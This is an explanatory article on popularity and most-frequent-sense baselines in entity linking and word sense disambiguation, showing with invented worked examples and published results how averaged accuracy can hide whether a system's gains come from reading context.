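# Popularity baselines as a check on the robustness claims of learned language systems

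## What is a popularity baseline, and what does a claim of robustness assert?

A popularity baseline is a rule that answers every question with the most frequent candidate, without using the context. Researchers run it on the same test as a learned language system to see how much of the system's score could come from frequency alone. They use it most in tasks where the system has to choose among several possible meanings of a word or name.

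The name "Michael Jordan" belongs to a famous basketball player and to a machine-learning scientist. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (Provatorova, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Michael Jordan published a paper on machine learning". A human reader picks the scientist, but the popularity baseline picks the player whatever the sentence, because writers mention the player far more often.

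A popularity baseline, which always picks the most common answer, is surprisingly hard to beat. Entity linking is the task of finding names in a text and matching each to an entry in a knowledge base, a catalogue of people, places and things. Ran, Shen and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Entity Linking Features for Emerging Entities* that on many real-world datasets for this task, frequency alone can give more than 80% accuracy. So a score of 82% doesn't show whether a system has learned to read sentences or only which Jordan is famous.

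### How the rule works

Researchers split their labelled examples into a training set, which the system learns from, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. Accuracy is the fraction of test items the system gets right. The popularity baseline's counts come from the training set or another large body of text, never from the test answers.

For each name the baseline needs a candidate set: all the entries that the name could refer to. It then needs a prior for each candidate, meaning the probability of that candidate before anyone reads the context. Wikipedia supplies both cheaply. Whenever an editor links the words "Michael Jordan" to a particular article, the link records which Jordan the editor meant. Counting the links gives the estimate:

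P(candidate given name) = count(name, candidate) / count(name)

The baseline scores each candidate by dividing the number of times the name refers to that candidate by the number of times the name refers to anything. Balog (2018), in *Entity-Oriented Search*, calls this ratio "commonness". The baseline returns the candidate with the highest ratio.

Here is a small table with invented counts, for a corpus of 200 linked names.

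| Name | Candidate | Count | Estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball player | 90 | 0.90 |
| Michael Jordan | scientist | 8 | 0.08 |
| Michael Jordan | botanist | 2 | 0.02 |
| Rome | city | 76 | 0.95 |
| Rome | television series | 4 | 0.05 |
| Gingerbread | phone operating system | 10 | 0.50 |
| Gingerbread | novel | 10 | 0.50 |

For the first two names, the rule answers with the player and the city. "Gingerbread" is a tie, so whoever runs the baseline has to fix a tie-break, such as a coin toss, before looking at the test answers. Choosing the winner after seeing them would inflate the score.

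If a name never occurs in the corpus, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the baseline needs a fallback. Chang, Spitkovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the word-expert approach for Named-Entity Disambiguation*, look for the name exactly as written, then ignoring capitalization, accents and punctuation, and finally among the names that differ from it by the fewest characters. On their news data, these steps raised the accuracy of the frequency rule from 69.4% to 71.3%. The last step can match the wrong person, since "Hank Williams" and "Tank Williams" are different people whose names differ by one letter.

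The corpus may also contain the name but not the right candidate. "Rey" may refer to a band or to the film character Rey Skywalker, whom Ran and colleagues use as an example of an entity too new for Wikipedia. Her count is zero, so her prior is zero and the rule can never choose her. Ran and colleagues cite a finding that almost half of all entities appear in the news before Wikipedia includes them, so this case is not rare.

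Real counts can be much more lopsided than the invented ones. Chang and colleagues collected links from Wikipedia and from a crawl of the wider web, and found 1,696 with the text "Hank Williams". Of these, 1,692 lead to the singer, two to one of his songs, one to a company executive and one to a basketball player.

The formula measures an entity's popularity for a given name, which can differ from its overall popularity. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) notes that the likeliest entity for "Trump" is Donald Trump, but for "Donald" it is Donald Duck. A rule that ranked candidates by overall fame could well choose Donald Trump both times. *Occurrence Statistics of Entities, Relations and Types on the Web* (2016), the source of the Gingerbread pair, also separates an entity's overall frequency from its share of the mentions of one name. Overall popularity can itself be measured in several ways, including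 incoming links and page views, and these measures may not agree. "We compared against popularity" is therefore an incomplete description unless the paper specifies which count it used.

### Three versions of the baseline

The coarsest version, usually called the majority-class baseline, gives the same answer for every item in a dataset. It suits tasks where every item draws on the same short list of labels. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), which is about models of protein sequences rather than text, describes estimating how often each label occurs in the training set and then predicting the most frequent one for every test item. This version is close to useless for names. On the invented table, it would answer "the basketball player" for every item, including Rome, and be right 90 times out of 200.

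For words and names, the usual popularity baseline picks the most common candidate for each one separately, as in the Jordan example. *ELEVANT* (2022), a tool for evaluating entity linkers, includes such a baseline, which predicts the entity that Wikipedia most often links with the text of the name. When the candidates are dictionary senses, this is called the most-frequent-sense baseline.

Many factual questions contain no ambiguous name. For these, a popularity baseline can group questions by type, or by relation (the kind of fact requested), and answer every question in a group with that group's most common answer in the training data. For example, it might answer "English" to every question about someone's native language. This requires identifying the kind of question, but not the person it is about.

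Partial-input baselines are a different check from popularity baselines, which only count answers and learn nothing about wording. In natural-language inference, where a system decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, researchers may train a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. If it does well, the wording of the hypotheses must contain clues to the labels.

### Why the rule scores so well

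Popularity baselines do well mostly because language is skewed. Balog reports that commonness follows a power law, with a few candidates accounting for nearly all references to a name and a long tail of others accounting for almost none. He considers it safe to discard candidates with a prior probability below about one in a thousand.

Because of the skew, a test set contains less ambiguity than its names would allow. The evaluation data used by Chang and colleagues contain 752 different names, of which 386 have an entry in the knowledge base. For 317 of those 386, every mention in the data refers to the same entity, so one correct fixed answer per name would resolve them all. In the development data, names with more than one candidate had 86 candidates each on average, according to one of the team's dictionaries, but most of these candidates never appear in the test documents.

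Word senses are also skewed, though less. Ng and Lee (1996), in *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense*, used 2,369 sentences containing the noun "interest" in one of six senses. The sense of money paid for the use of money accounts for 1,253 of them, or 53%, while the sense of a quality that causes attention accounts for 11. A random guess among the six senses would be right about 17% of the time, so always choosing the money sense, without reading the sentence, is about three times as accurate.

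Skew helps the rule because test sets usually preserve it. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, observe that the standard entity-linking datasets are random samples of sources such as news articles and tweets, where popular entities appear more often. They built a dataset, ShadowLink, to correct for this. Ng and Lee also split their sentences at random, testing on 600 and training on the other 1,769, and repeated the split a hundred times. Each sense kept roughly the same share in both parts, so the most common sense in training was also the most common in testing.

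A popularity baseline's score also depends on the metric. Accuracy gives every item the same weight, so frequent answers dominate it. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (2022) uses the example of hate speech: most tweets are not hateful, yet the hateful ones are the reason for building the detector. A detector that never flagged anything would be useless despite its high accuracy. One remedy is a macro-average, which scores each class separately and averages the results, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Macro-averages still depend on the sample. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024) includes one dataset in which all the items have the same label, so majority prediction gets a perfect macro-averaged score of 1.0.

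All of this fits in one line. If test items arrive with the same frequencies as the counted text, the expected accuracy of the per-name rule is

Σ over names m of P(m) × max over candidates c of P(c given m)

Here P(m) is the share of test items that contain the name m, and the second factor is the share of those items for which the most popular candidate is correct. In the invented table, "Michael Jordan" makes up half of the items, "Rome" 40% and "Gingerbread" 10%, so the rule's expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.88, compared with about 0.42 for a random pick among each name's candidates. In *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* (2022), every popularity method also outperformed a random pick on real data.

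The formula gives the highest possible score for any rule that uses only the name. If the test texts favour a different candidate from the texts used for counting, the rule's score is the share of test texts that refer to the candidate it picked, which may be much smaller. On a test with exactly one item for each of the seven candidates in the table, the rule would get three out of seven right, or 43%, down from 88%, although neither the rule nor the names have changed.

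### What a robustness claim asserts

Calling a system robust means claiming that it stays accurate when the mix or kind of inputs changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the usual standard of generalization in machine learning as good performance on new samples from the same distribution as the training data. A held-out test set measures this. Robustness concerns performance on a different distribution, and the definitions that *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) surveys typically assume that the system had no access to the new data during training.

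The claim also has to specify the kind of change. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) separates shifts in the inputs, such as a new topic or style of writing, from shifts in how often each answer is correct. A popularity baseline is sensitive only to the second kind. Paraphrasing every sentence around "Michael Jordan", or filling it with spelling mistakes, does not change the baseline's score, because the baseline does not use the sentence. Increasing the share of items about the scientist, however, can lower the score sharply.

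*Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) reports a real example of this kind of collapse. Applying the most common label from one collection of tweets to every tweet in a second collection, which had a different mix of labels, scored 0.05 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Assigning all possible labels to every tweet scored 0.48.

Some definitions of robustness require only consistency. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a model that does very badly in training and equally badly in testing still counts as robust. This definition is coherent, but a rule that ignores its input can fully satisfy it, so it seems wiser to require both accuracy and consistency.

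One average score on one sample cannot establish robustness. Chang and colleagues ran the same frequency rule, their best, on two sets of development data and got 72.1% on news and 88.5% on web pages. Manual inspection showed that the web mentions were more heavily skewed towards the most popular entities. Their trained classifier, which does read the context, rose by about as much, from 77.1% to 93.8%. Somebody who saw only the web results might think the problem was nearly solved, even though the scores on news were much lower.

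A second sample helps if we know what score to expect on it. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compares more than 350 models, plotting each model's score on familiar data against its score on shifted data and fitting a trend line to the fully fine-tuned models. A model has "effective robustness" to the extent that it lies above this line, towards the diagonal where the two scores are equal. A model that scores higher on both kinds of data but stays on the line has no effective robustness.

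A single average can also hide which items a system gets right. A system that reads the context and makes errors on 12% of the items for every candidate in the invented table would score 88%, the same as the popularity baseline. On the test with equal numbers of items for each candidate, its expected score would still be 88%, while the baseline would drop to 43%. Scoring dominant cases, where the most popular candidate is correct, separately from minority cases, where it is not, would show the difference between the two, which the original average hides.

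## How can a system beat the baseline without being more robust?

A total score adds up correct answers on dominant and minority cases, so it can rise because of either group. To separate them, let w be the share of dominant cases in a test, and let A_dominant and A_minority be the system's accuracy within each group. Correct answers on dominant cases make up a fraction w × A_dominant of the whole test, and correct answers on minority cases make up (1 − w) × A_minority. The overall accuracy is therefore

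A = w × A_dominant + (1 − w) × A_minority

The popularity baseline gets every dominant case right and every minority case wrong. Putting those accuracies, 1 and 0, into the formula gives A = w, so the baseline's score equals the share of dominant cases. For this to hold, researchers have to sort the items by the same counts and tie-breaks as the baseline. If they sort by page views but run the baseline on link counts, the score and the share can differ.

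Research on classifiers that pick up misleading cues uses the same sum. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) computes average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its size in the training data, and also reports the accuracy of the worst-performing group.

### A one-point gain

Here is an invented test of 1,000 items, 800 of them dominant cases, with the results of an old system and a new one.

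| | Items | Baseline right | Old system right | New system right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant cases | 800 | 800 (100%) | 776 (97%) | 792 (99%) |
| Minority cases | 200 | 0 (0%) | 60 (30%) | 54 (27%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 836 (83.6%) | 846 (84.6%) |

The new system beats the baseline by 4.6 points and the old system by one point. Its whole gain over the old system comes from the dominant cases, where it gets 16 more right. It gets six fewer right on the minority cases, where context matters most. A paper could still report both margins truthfully and present them as progress in reading context.

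Suppose for simplicity that every name has only two candidates. A system's lead over the baseline is then the number of times it departs from the popular answer and is right, minus the number of times it departs and is wrong. The old system departs 84 times and is right 60 times and wrong 24 times, so it leads by 36 items. The new system departs 62 times and is right 54 times and wrong 8 times, so it leads by 46.

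The new system could produce this pattern without using any new clues from the sentences. Its developers could have given the prior more weight, so that the system needs stronger evidence before it departs from the popular answer. The system then loses a few correct departures but avoids more incorrect ones, which raises its score on this test. Giving the prior more weight need not be a fault, since a prior is real evidence, but it doesn't make the system more robust.

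Whether the trade raises overall accuracy also depends on w, the share of items that are dominant cases. Subtracting the old system's accuracy from the new one's gives 0.02w − 0.03(1 − w), or 0.05w − 0.03, so the new system scores higher when w is above 0.6. With an even split, the old system scores 63.5% and the new one 63.0%, against 50% for the baseline. If 95% of the items are dominant cases, the old system scores about 93.7%, below the baseline's 95%, while the new one scores 95.4%. Someone who ran only this last test might conclude that the old system had learned nothing, although it gets more minority cases right than either the new system or the baseline.

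All of these figures assume that each group's accuracy stays the same when the mix changes. *ProME* (2026) calls this kind of change subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but the distribution of items within each group stays fixed. It is the simplest change to study because researchers can calculate the effect from the two group accuracies without collecting new data.

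One fix is to report the score on an even mix of dominant and minority cases. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) calls this "adjusted accuracy" and finds in its experiments that higher adjusted accuracy tends to go with higher worst-group accuracy. But that tendency doesn't guarantee anything about a particular pair of systems. If the new system had scored 100% on dominant cases and 28% on minority cases, its even-mix score would have been 64.0%, higher than the old system's 63.5%, and the average would again have hidden the drop on minority cases. Reporting both group accuracies is safer because it would show the drop.

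### The share of headroom gained

Researchers sometimes rescale a score so that the baseline counts as zero and a perfect system as one. The formula is

headroom gained = (A − w) / (1 − w)

The old system gains 3.6 of the 20 points above the baseline, or 18%, and the new one gains 4.6, or 23%. This share doesn't measure success on the minority cases, even though those are exactly the cases the baseline misses. It rises by five points while minority accuracy falls by three.

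Substituting the decomposition for A shows why:

headroom gained = A_minority − [w / (1 − w)] × (1 − A_dominant)

The second term is a penalty for errors on dominant cases. With w = 0.8, the factor in square brackets is 4, so each percentage point of error on dominant cases lowers headroom by four points. The old system gets 30 − 4 × 3 = 18, and the new one gets 27 − 4 × 1 = 23. Cutting the dominant error rate from 3% to 1% adds eight points, which outweighs the three-point drop in the first term. The factor grows as the test becomes more skewed, reaching 19 at w = 0.95.

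The formula's one good use is to set a lower limit on minority accuracy, which must be at least the share of headroom gained because the penalty can't be negative. A reader given only the total score and the baseline can still infer that the new system gets at least 23% of minority cases right. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) compares models with a rule that always gives the most frequent value of each grammatical feature, and takes a score above that rule to mean that a model has captured more than the dominant pattern. This is a sound inference, since no system can pass the baseline without getting some minority cases right. But a rise in the lower limit doesn't mean that minority accuracy has risen.

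Beating the most frequent answer is also a low bar. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a fraction of the same form, but replace the perfect score with the score of a published deep-learning model. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles in the Nature, Science and Cell families of journals. For each task, they had Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, write a baseline that could use no pretrained weights and had to run on an ordinary processor within 30 minutes. The median baseline recovered 95.5% of the gap between the score of a trivial predictor, such as the most common class, and that of the published model. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published model.

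The scripts were not all that simple. Of the 157 that produced a score, 47 used a neural-network library, and the documentation that the language model could read gave the published score for most of the tasks. The tasks also come from the sciences, not language processing. Even so, the result suggests that a paper on names or word senses should include a method of intermediate complexity between the popularity baseline and the full system, such as a rule that counts which words tend to appear next to each candidate. If that rule achieves most of the full system's gain over the baseline, the elaborate part of the system has contributed little.

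### Is the fall on minority cases real?

Six items out of 200 is a small difference. For two accuracies measured on separate samples of 200, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The observed fall on minority cases is three percentage points, with a standard error of 4.5, so a 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 6. The data show no gain on these cases and so don't support a claim that the new system is more robust. They don't establish that it is less robust either, because the interval includes a rise.

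This calculation throws away information, because both systems answered the same items. Some minority cases are easy and some are nearly hopeless, which affects both systems. McNemar's test, a significance test for two systems on shared items, removes this shared difficulty by counting only the items that exactly one system gets right. If the systems are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama, a general model made by Meta.

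The totals of 60 and 54 do not determine how many disagreements there were, so the example needs more invented detail.

| | Dominant cases | Minority cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 772 | 44 | 816 |
| Only the old system right | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the new system right | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Neither right | 4 | 130 | 134 |

The systems disagree on 26 minority cases, splitting 16 to 10. Tossing 26 coins gives a split at least that uneven about 33% of the time (p = 0.33), so the fall could easily be chance. The headline gain of one point could also be chance, since the overall split of 30 to 20 has a p-value of 0.20. Only the improvement on dominant cases, where the split is 20 to 4, is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0015).

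Much of this holds whatever the pattern of disagreement between the two systems. On dominant cases, the totals of 776 and 792 give a p-value of 0.007 or lower for every possible pattern. On minority cases, only one of the 55 possible patterns reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. In that pattern, the new system gains no items and loses exactly six (p = 0.031). Papers should still publish the disagreements, or better, the answers to every item, so that readers do not have to work out these limits themselves.

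The test has several versions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the large-sample version, which squares the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement and divides by their sum. For the minority cases that is 6² / 26, or 1.4, well below the 3.8 needed for significance at the 0.05 level. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares methods of detecting machine-written reviews, uses exact coin-toss probabilities for fewer than 25 disagreements and a corrected large-sample formula for 25 or more. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a variant called mid-p for right-or-wrong data. It counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, so it is a little less strict than the exact test, and it gives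 a p-value of 0.25 for the minority cases.

The choice between the large-sample and exact versions of the test matters only near the significance threshold, but some published comparisons fall near it. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, re-examined a gap of 0.46 points between two language models on 10,042 shared items. The large-sample version gives p = 0.049 and the exact version p = 0.054. Researchers should therefore choose the version before they see the results.

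A larger problem is that minority cases are a slice of the test, and often a thin one. Kotawala gives the number of shared items needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% probability:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

The item-by-item difference between the two systems has a variance of about 0.129 on the minority cases. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,130 minority cases, or a test of about 5,600 items with the same mix. With 200 minority cases, the smallest difference the test would detect four times out of five is about seven points.

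Even a full benchmark can be too small to detect typical gains reliably, and a slice of it has fewer items still. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, Card and colleagues estimated that a comparison with the best model of the time could reliably detect only gains of 1.6 points or more, but the papers that claimed a new record on it reported an average gain of 0.6. Card and colleagues also warn that when a small test does produce a significant result, the observed difference is likely to exaggerate the true one. A non-significant result on 200 minority cases therefore doesn't settle whether the systems differ. Kotawala likewise notes that classing a model ranking as unresolved doesn't mean that the two models are equal.

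### Counting items or counting entities

Researchers can average minority accuracy over items or over entities. Suppose one overshadowed entity accounts for 100 of the 200 minority items, and fifty other entities account for two each. The old system gets 20 of the frequent entity's items right and 40 of the other 100. The new system gets 4 of the frequent entity's items right and 50 of the others.

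Averaged over items, accuracy falls from 30% to 27%, as before. Averaging over entities gives each entity equal weight, like the macro-average in the previous section. The frequent entity then counts for only one part in 51, and accuracy on the same answers rises from 39.6% to 49.1%. The item average estimates how often users will see an error if their questions are distributed like the test's, while the entity average estimates how well the system handles an entity picked at random from the list. The entity average seems closer to what people mean by a claim about the long tail, but a paper should state which one it uses. The same choice arises with word senses, because one sense may supply most of the minority cases.

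The grouping also affects the significance test. In this example, all 16 items that only the old system gets right concern the same entity. McNemar's test treats them as 16 independent events, although they may all come from one change in how the new system handles one name. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters. Allowing for them can change the conclusions. In the top ten of a large multiple-choice benchmark, the data could not separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs, and this rose to six when Kotawala grouped the questions by school subject.

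The score for the worst entity is nearly meaningless when each entity has only two items. If a system has a 40% chance of getting each item right, it will miss both items for about a third of the entities, so the worst entity among fifty will almost certainly score zero. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), an image benchmark for robustness, shows that worst-group accuracy tends to drop as the number of groups grows, and proposes averaging the few worst groups instead. Two reasonably large groups are usually more informative than fifty tiny ones.

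Coarse groups can also hide differences within them. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether language models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a minimally different ungrammatical one. It used 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns, built once with common words and once with very rare ones. For the seven models without chat training, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rare words. The median change was a gain of 0.4 points for word forms, such as agreement endings, but a loss of 2.7 points for syntax. The effects were strongest where the model had to know something about the particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object. A popularity check on names could show a similar split, with accuracy holding up for some kinds of entity and falling for others.

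### What each test can show

The decomposition shows where a gain occurs, but not how the system arrived at its answers. Researchers can use other tests to study that, and the popularity baseline's result on each is known.

| Test | Result for the popularity baseline | What it measures in a system |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison on the same items | w | Whether right departures outnumber wrong ones |
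| Stratified accuracy | 100% on dominant cases, 0% on minority cases | Where the gains and losses fall |
| Agreement with the baseline | 100% | How often the system gives the popular answer |
| Neutral contexts | The popular answer every time | The default when there is no clue |
| Pairs of texts with the same name and different correct answers | No pair fully right | Whether the context changes the answer |
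| Changed mix of cases | The new w | Whether the ranking of systems survives |

The comparison on the same items is the easiest of these to make, and people often conclude too much from it. A high baseline score shows that the test is skewed, but not whether a system relies on the skew. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the partial-input baselines of the previous section. The researchers kept one part of each input, such as the question, and replaced the other part, such as the passage, with one from a random item. A system that uses both parts should then change its answer.

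The strength of the shortcuts in a dataset was a poor predictor of how much systems relied on them. In reading comprehension, partial-input models beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, so the data contained strong shortcuts, yet systems trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time. On MNLI, a natural-language inference dataset, partial-input models beat the baseline by 20 to 30 points, but some systems changed their answers only about half the time.

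In the same experiments, one model's score rose while its use of context fell. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model, more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy improved. But on MNLI, the share of answers it changed after the swap fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three sets of them. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen the test data during training, which would raise its accuracy even if it ignored the context. Their test is also imperfect, because a system could pass it just by checking whether the two parts share words.

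A low baseline score is no more conclusive than a high one. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples of trivial patterns that appear only when both parts of the input are present. In one group of items, a hypothesis about a crying boy is labeled "contradiction" when the premise mentions a camera. Only a model given both the premise and the hypothesis can exploit this pattern. Likewise, a test on which the popularity baseline scores 20% might still contain shortcuts, such as one giveaway word for each entity.

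Agreement with the baseline is most informative on minority cases, because on dominant cases the popular answer is correct and a system that reads carefully gives the same answer as one that always picks the most popular candidate. If nearly all of a system's errors on minority cases are the most popular candidate rather than some other wrong one, popularity is a plausible cause. This pattern is still only a correlation, as Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) stress in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They set out assumptions about what else could produce the match and adjusted for those factors before estimating an effect.

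A related check compares a system's score with the score it would get by giving the same answers in the same proportions but at random. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) applies this check to models that label emotions in speech. The random score is the sum, across all labels, of the share of the model's answers that have the label multiplied by the share of items for which that label is correct. In the invented example with two candidates per name, the old system gives the popular answer on 91.6% of items and the new one on 93.8%, so their random scores are 75.0% and 76.3%. The old system scores 8.6 points above its random score and the new one 8.3 points above, so the new system's more frequent use of the popular answer accounts for its whole gain.

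Neutral contexts isolate this preference for popular entities. "Michael Jordan arrived on Tuesday" gives no hint about which Jordan is meant, so the answer shows the system's default. ShadowLink, the dataset of overshadowed entities, uses such sentences. Defaulting to the popular entity is not an error in itself, because the system has to give some answer. The test becomes informative when the neutral sentence is paired with one that does contain a clue. A neutral sentence is also better than no context at all, because a system that has never seen a bare name may behave oddly for that reason alone. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues make this point about removing part of an input.

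The most direct way to test whether a system uses clues in the context is with pairs of texts that use the same name for different people. One text might say that Michael Jordan published a paper on machine learning, and the other that he scored forty points. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The popularity baseline gives the same answer twice, so it never gets a pair right, while choosing between the two candidates at random would get a quarter of them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a similar test for natural-language inference. For items that a partial-input model had labelled correctly, the context was edited until a different label became correct. Models trained on the full input often changed their answer to match the edit. So a system trained on data full of shortcuts can still use context. However,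 people write or select these pairs to have clear clues, and the clues in ordinary text are often less clear.

A changed mix can come from reweighting existing items or collecting new ones. Reweighting tests only the effect of different proportions, while new items may also include different kinds of minority cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested this by changing the species within the minority group of a bird-photo benchmark, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. A minority score on known overshadowed entities may likewise not carry over to others.

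If results on the new collection are reported only as one total, the same problem returns. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took benchmarks where models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, and searched the shifted data for subsets with the opposite pattern. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, they found such a subset covering about half of the 52,823 items. A search for reversals will tend to find some, but the researchers tested the subsets on models left out of the search, and random subsets did not show the reversal.

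*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) adds a second check to the "effective robustness" of the previous section. Besides lying above the trend line, a modified model should be more accurate on the shifted data than the original. The paper calls this difference in accuracy relative robustness. On the even mix, the new system's relative robustness is −0.5 points, so it is less accurate than the old one.

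### Reading the verdict

A system scores below the baseline when its errors on dominant cases outnumber its correct answers on minority cases. The simple rule is then better for practical use on that mix of items, but the system may still use context well. A system with 90% accuracy on dominant cases and 39% on minority cases would score 79.8% on the invented test, just under the baseline, and 64.5% on an even mix, higher than either of the others. Rejecting it for its total score would mean rejecting the system that is most robust of the three to a change in the mix.

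The baseline gets every dominant case right, so a system that beats it must get some minority cases right. The useful comparison is then with an earlier system. If the new system improves on the earlier one only in dominant cases, as in the worked example, the paper can claim higher accuracy on tests with a similar mix, but not that the system has become better at resisting popularity.

An improvement on both groups is the strongest result, because the new system then scores higher at every value of w. For instance, a system that got 784 dominant cases and 90 minority cases right would score 87.4%, and its 15-point rise on minority cases would be about twice what a test of this size can reliably detect. That would support a claim that the system is robust to changes in how often the popular answer is correct. A claim that it also copes with new entities or new styles of text would need a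 test that contains them.

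## What did the most-frequent-sense baseline reveal about word sense disambiguation?

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing, from a fixed list of senses, the one a word has in a particular sentence. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, gives the example of "shot", which may be an injection, a throw at a basket or a measure of whisky. For English, the list usually comes from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that makes very fine distinctions between senses. The most-frequent-sense baseline always assigns a word its most common sense. Researchers have compared their systems with it for more than thirty years, and for much of that time the systems were only slightly better.

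### A lower bound

Around 1990, researchers usually tested a program on a few hand-picked words, and nobody could say whether 70% was a good score. One researcher reported about 70% for the noun "interest" and warned that other words might be harder. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) suspected that "interest" was one of the hard ones. *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, their paper, proposed the most-frequent-sense baseline as a lower bound to make such scores interpretable.

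They computed the most-frequent-sense baseline for twelve words from earlier papers and compared it with the results of a program by Yarowsky, which used the hundred words around each occurrence. Four of the words show the range of results.

| Word | Baseline | Yarowsky's program |
|---|---|---|
| issue | 96% | 94% |
| duty | 87% | 96% |
| interest | 60% | 72% |
| mole | 59% | 99% |
| Average of all twelve | 70% | 92% |

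The program was far more accurate on "issue" (94%) than on "interest" (72%). But always choosing the most frequent sense, without reading the sentence, would have beaten the program on "issue" and scored 12 points below it on "interest". The program took no account of how common each sense was, which put it at a disadvantage on a word with one overwhelmingly common sense.

For the baseline in this table, Gale and colleagues took each word's most common sense from the test set because they weren't sure how to estimate it in advance. They admitted that this was cheating. Their figures are the highest that any fixed answer could score on those words, so a baseline with counts from elsewhere would score the same or lower.

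They also drew a random sample of 97 words, to avoid relying on words that researchers had picked for being difficult. Only 30 of these had more than one sense. The baseline scored 93% averaged over all occurrences, and 81% without the unambiguous words. Giving each of the 30 ambiguous words equal weight lowered it to 75%, with "virus" at 98% and "drive" at 49%. Because the score can vary this much on the same sample, researchers who report a baseline have to specify which words they counted and how they averaged the scores.

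Gale and colleagues also noticed that a word almost always keeps one sense throughout an article. This suggested an easy way to test a program, by checking whether it gives a word the same sense throughout an article. But the baseline would pass perfectly, because it always gives a word the same sense. Like the definitions of robustness that require only consistency, this check needs a second test that a constant answer fails, and they had not found an easy one.

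### Two sources of counts

Without the test answers, researchers usually build the baseline in one of two ways. The simpler is to take the first sense WordNet lists for each word, since WordNet orders senses by estimated frequency. The other is to count the senses of each word in labelled training text and take the most common one. Most later work counts them in SemCor, a collection of English texts with hand-assigned WordNet senses.

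Ng and Lee tried both in 1996, on a much larger dataset than the "interest" data described earlier. Linguistics students labelled 192,800 occurrences of 191 very common and very ambiguous words. The nouns averaged 7.8 senses and the verbs 12. The sentences came from the Wall Street Journal and the Brown corpus, which mixes fiction, religion, science and news.

Their program, LEXAS, stored every training sentence as a set of features, such as the parts of speech of the neighbouring words, the words that often occur nearby and short fixed phrases like "in the interest of". For a new sentence, it found the most similar stored one and gave the ambiguous word the sense it had there.

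| Test set | WordNet's first sense | Commonest sense in training | LEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus (7,119 items) | 40.5% | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Wall Street Journal (14,139 items) | 44.8% | 63.7% | 68.6% |

On the newspaper text, the choice of sense counts affects accuracy more than LEXAS's use of context does. LEXAS beats WordNet's first sense by 23.8 points, but always choosing a word's most frequent sense in the training sentences gains 18.9 of those points, and reading the context adds the other 4.9. Word use in a financial newspaper differs from that in the texts used to order WordNet's senses, and a rule based on training counts can adapt to the difference without reading any test sentences.

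LEXAS is 14.6 points more accurate on the newspaper than on the Brown corpus, but this is weak evidence of greater skill with news because the training-count baseline rises by even more, 16.6 points. On both sets, LEXAS closes about 13% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Ng and Lee attribute the lower Brown scores to the variety of texts in that corpus, and the baseline figures fit that explanation.

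A gain of 13% was still worth publishing in 1996. Ng and Lee report that the only earlier test on a comparable scale, by George Miller's group at Princeton, had found that using the surrounding words did slightly worse than always choosing the most frequent sense. Results were much better for single words with plenty of training data. On "interest", with 1,769 training sentences, LEXAS reached 87.4% accuracy, while the most frequent sense accounted for only 53% of uses.

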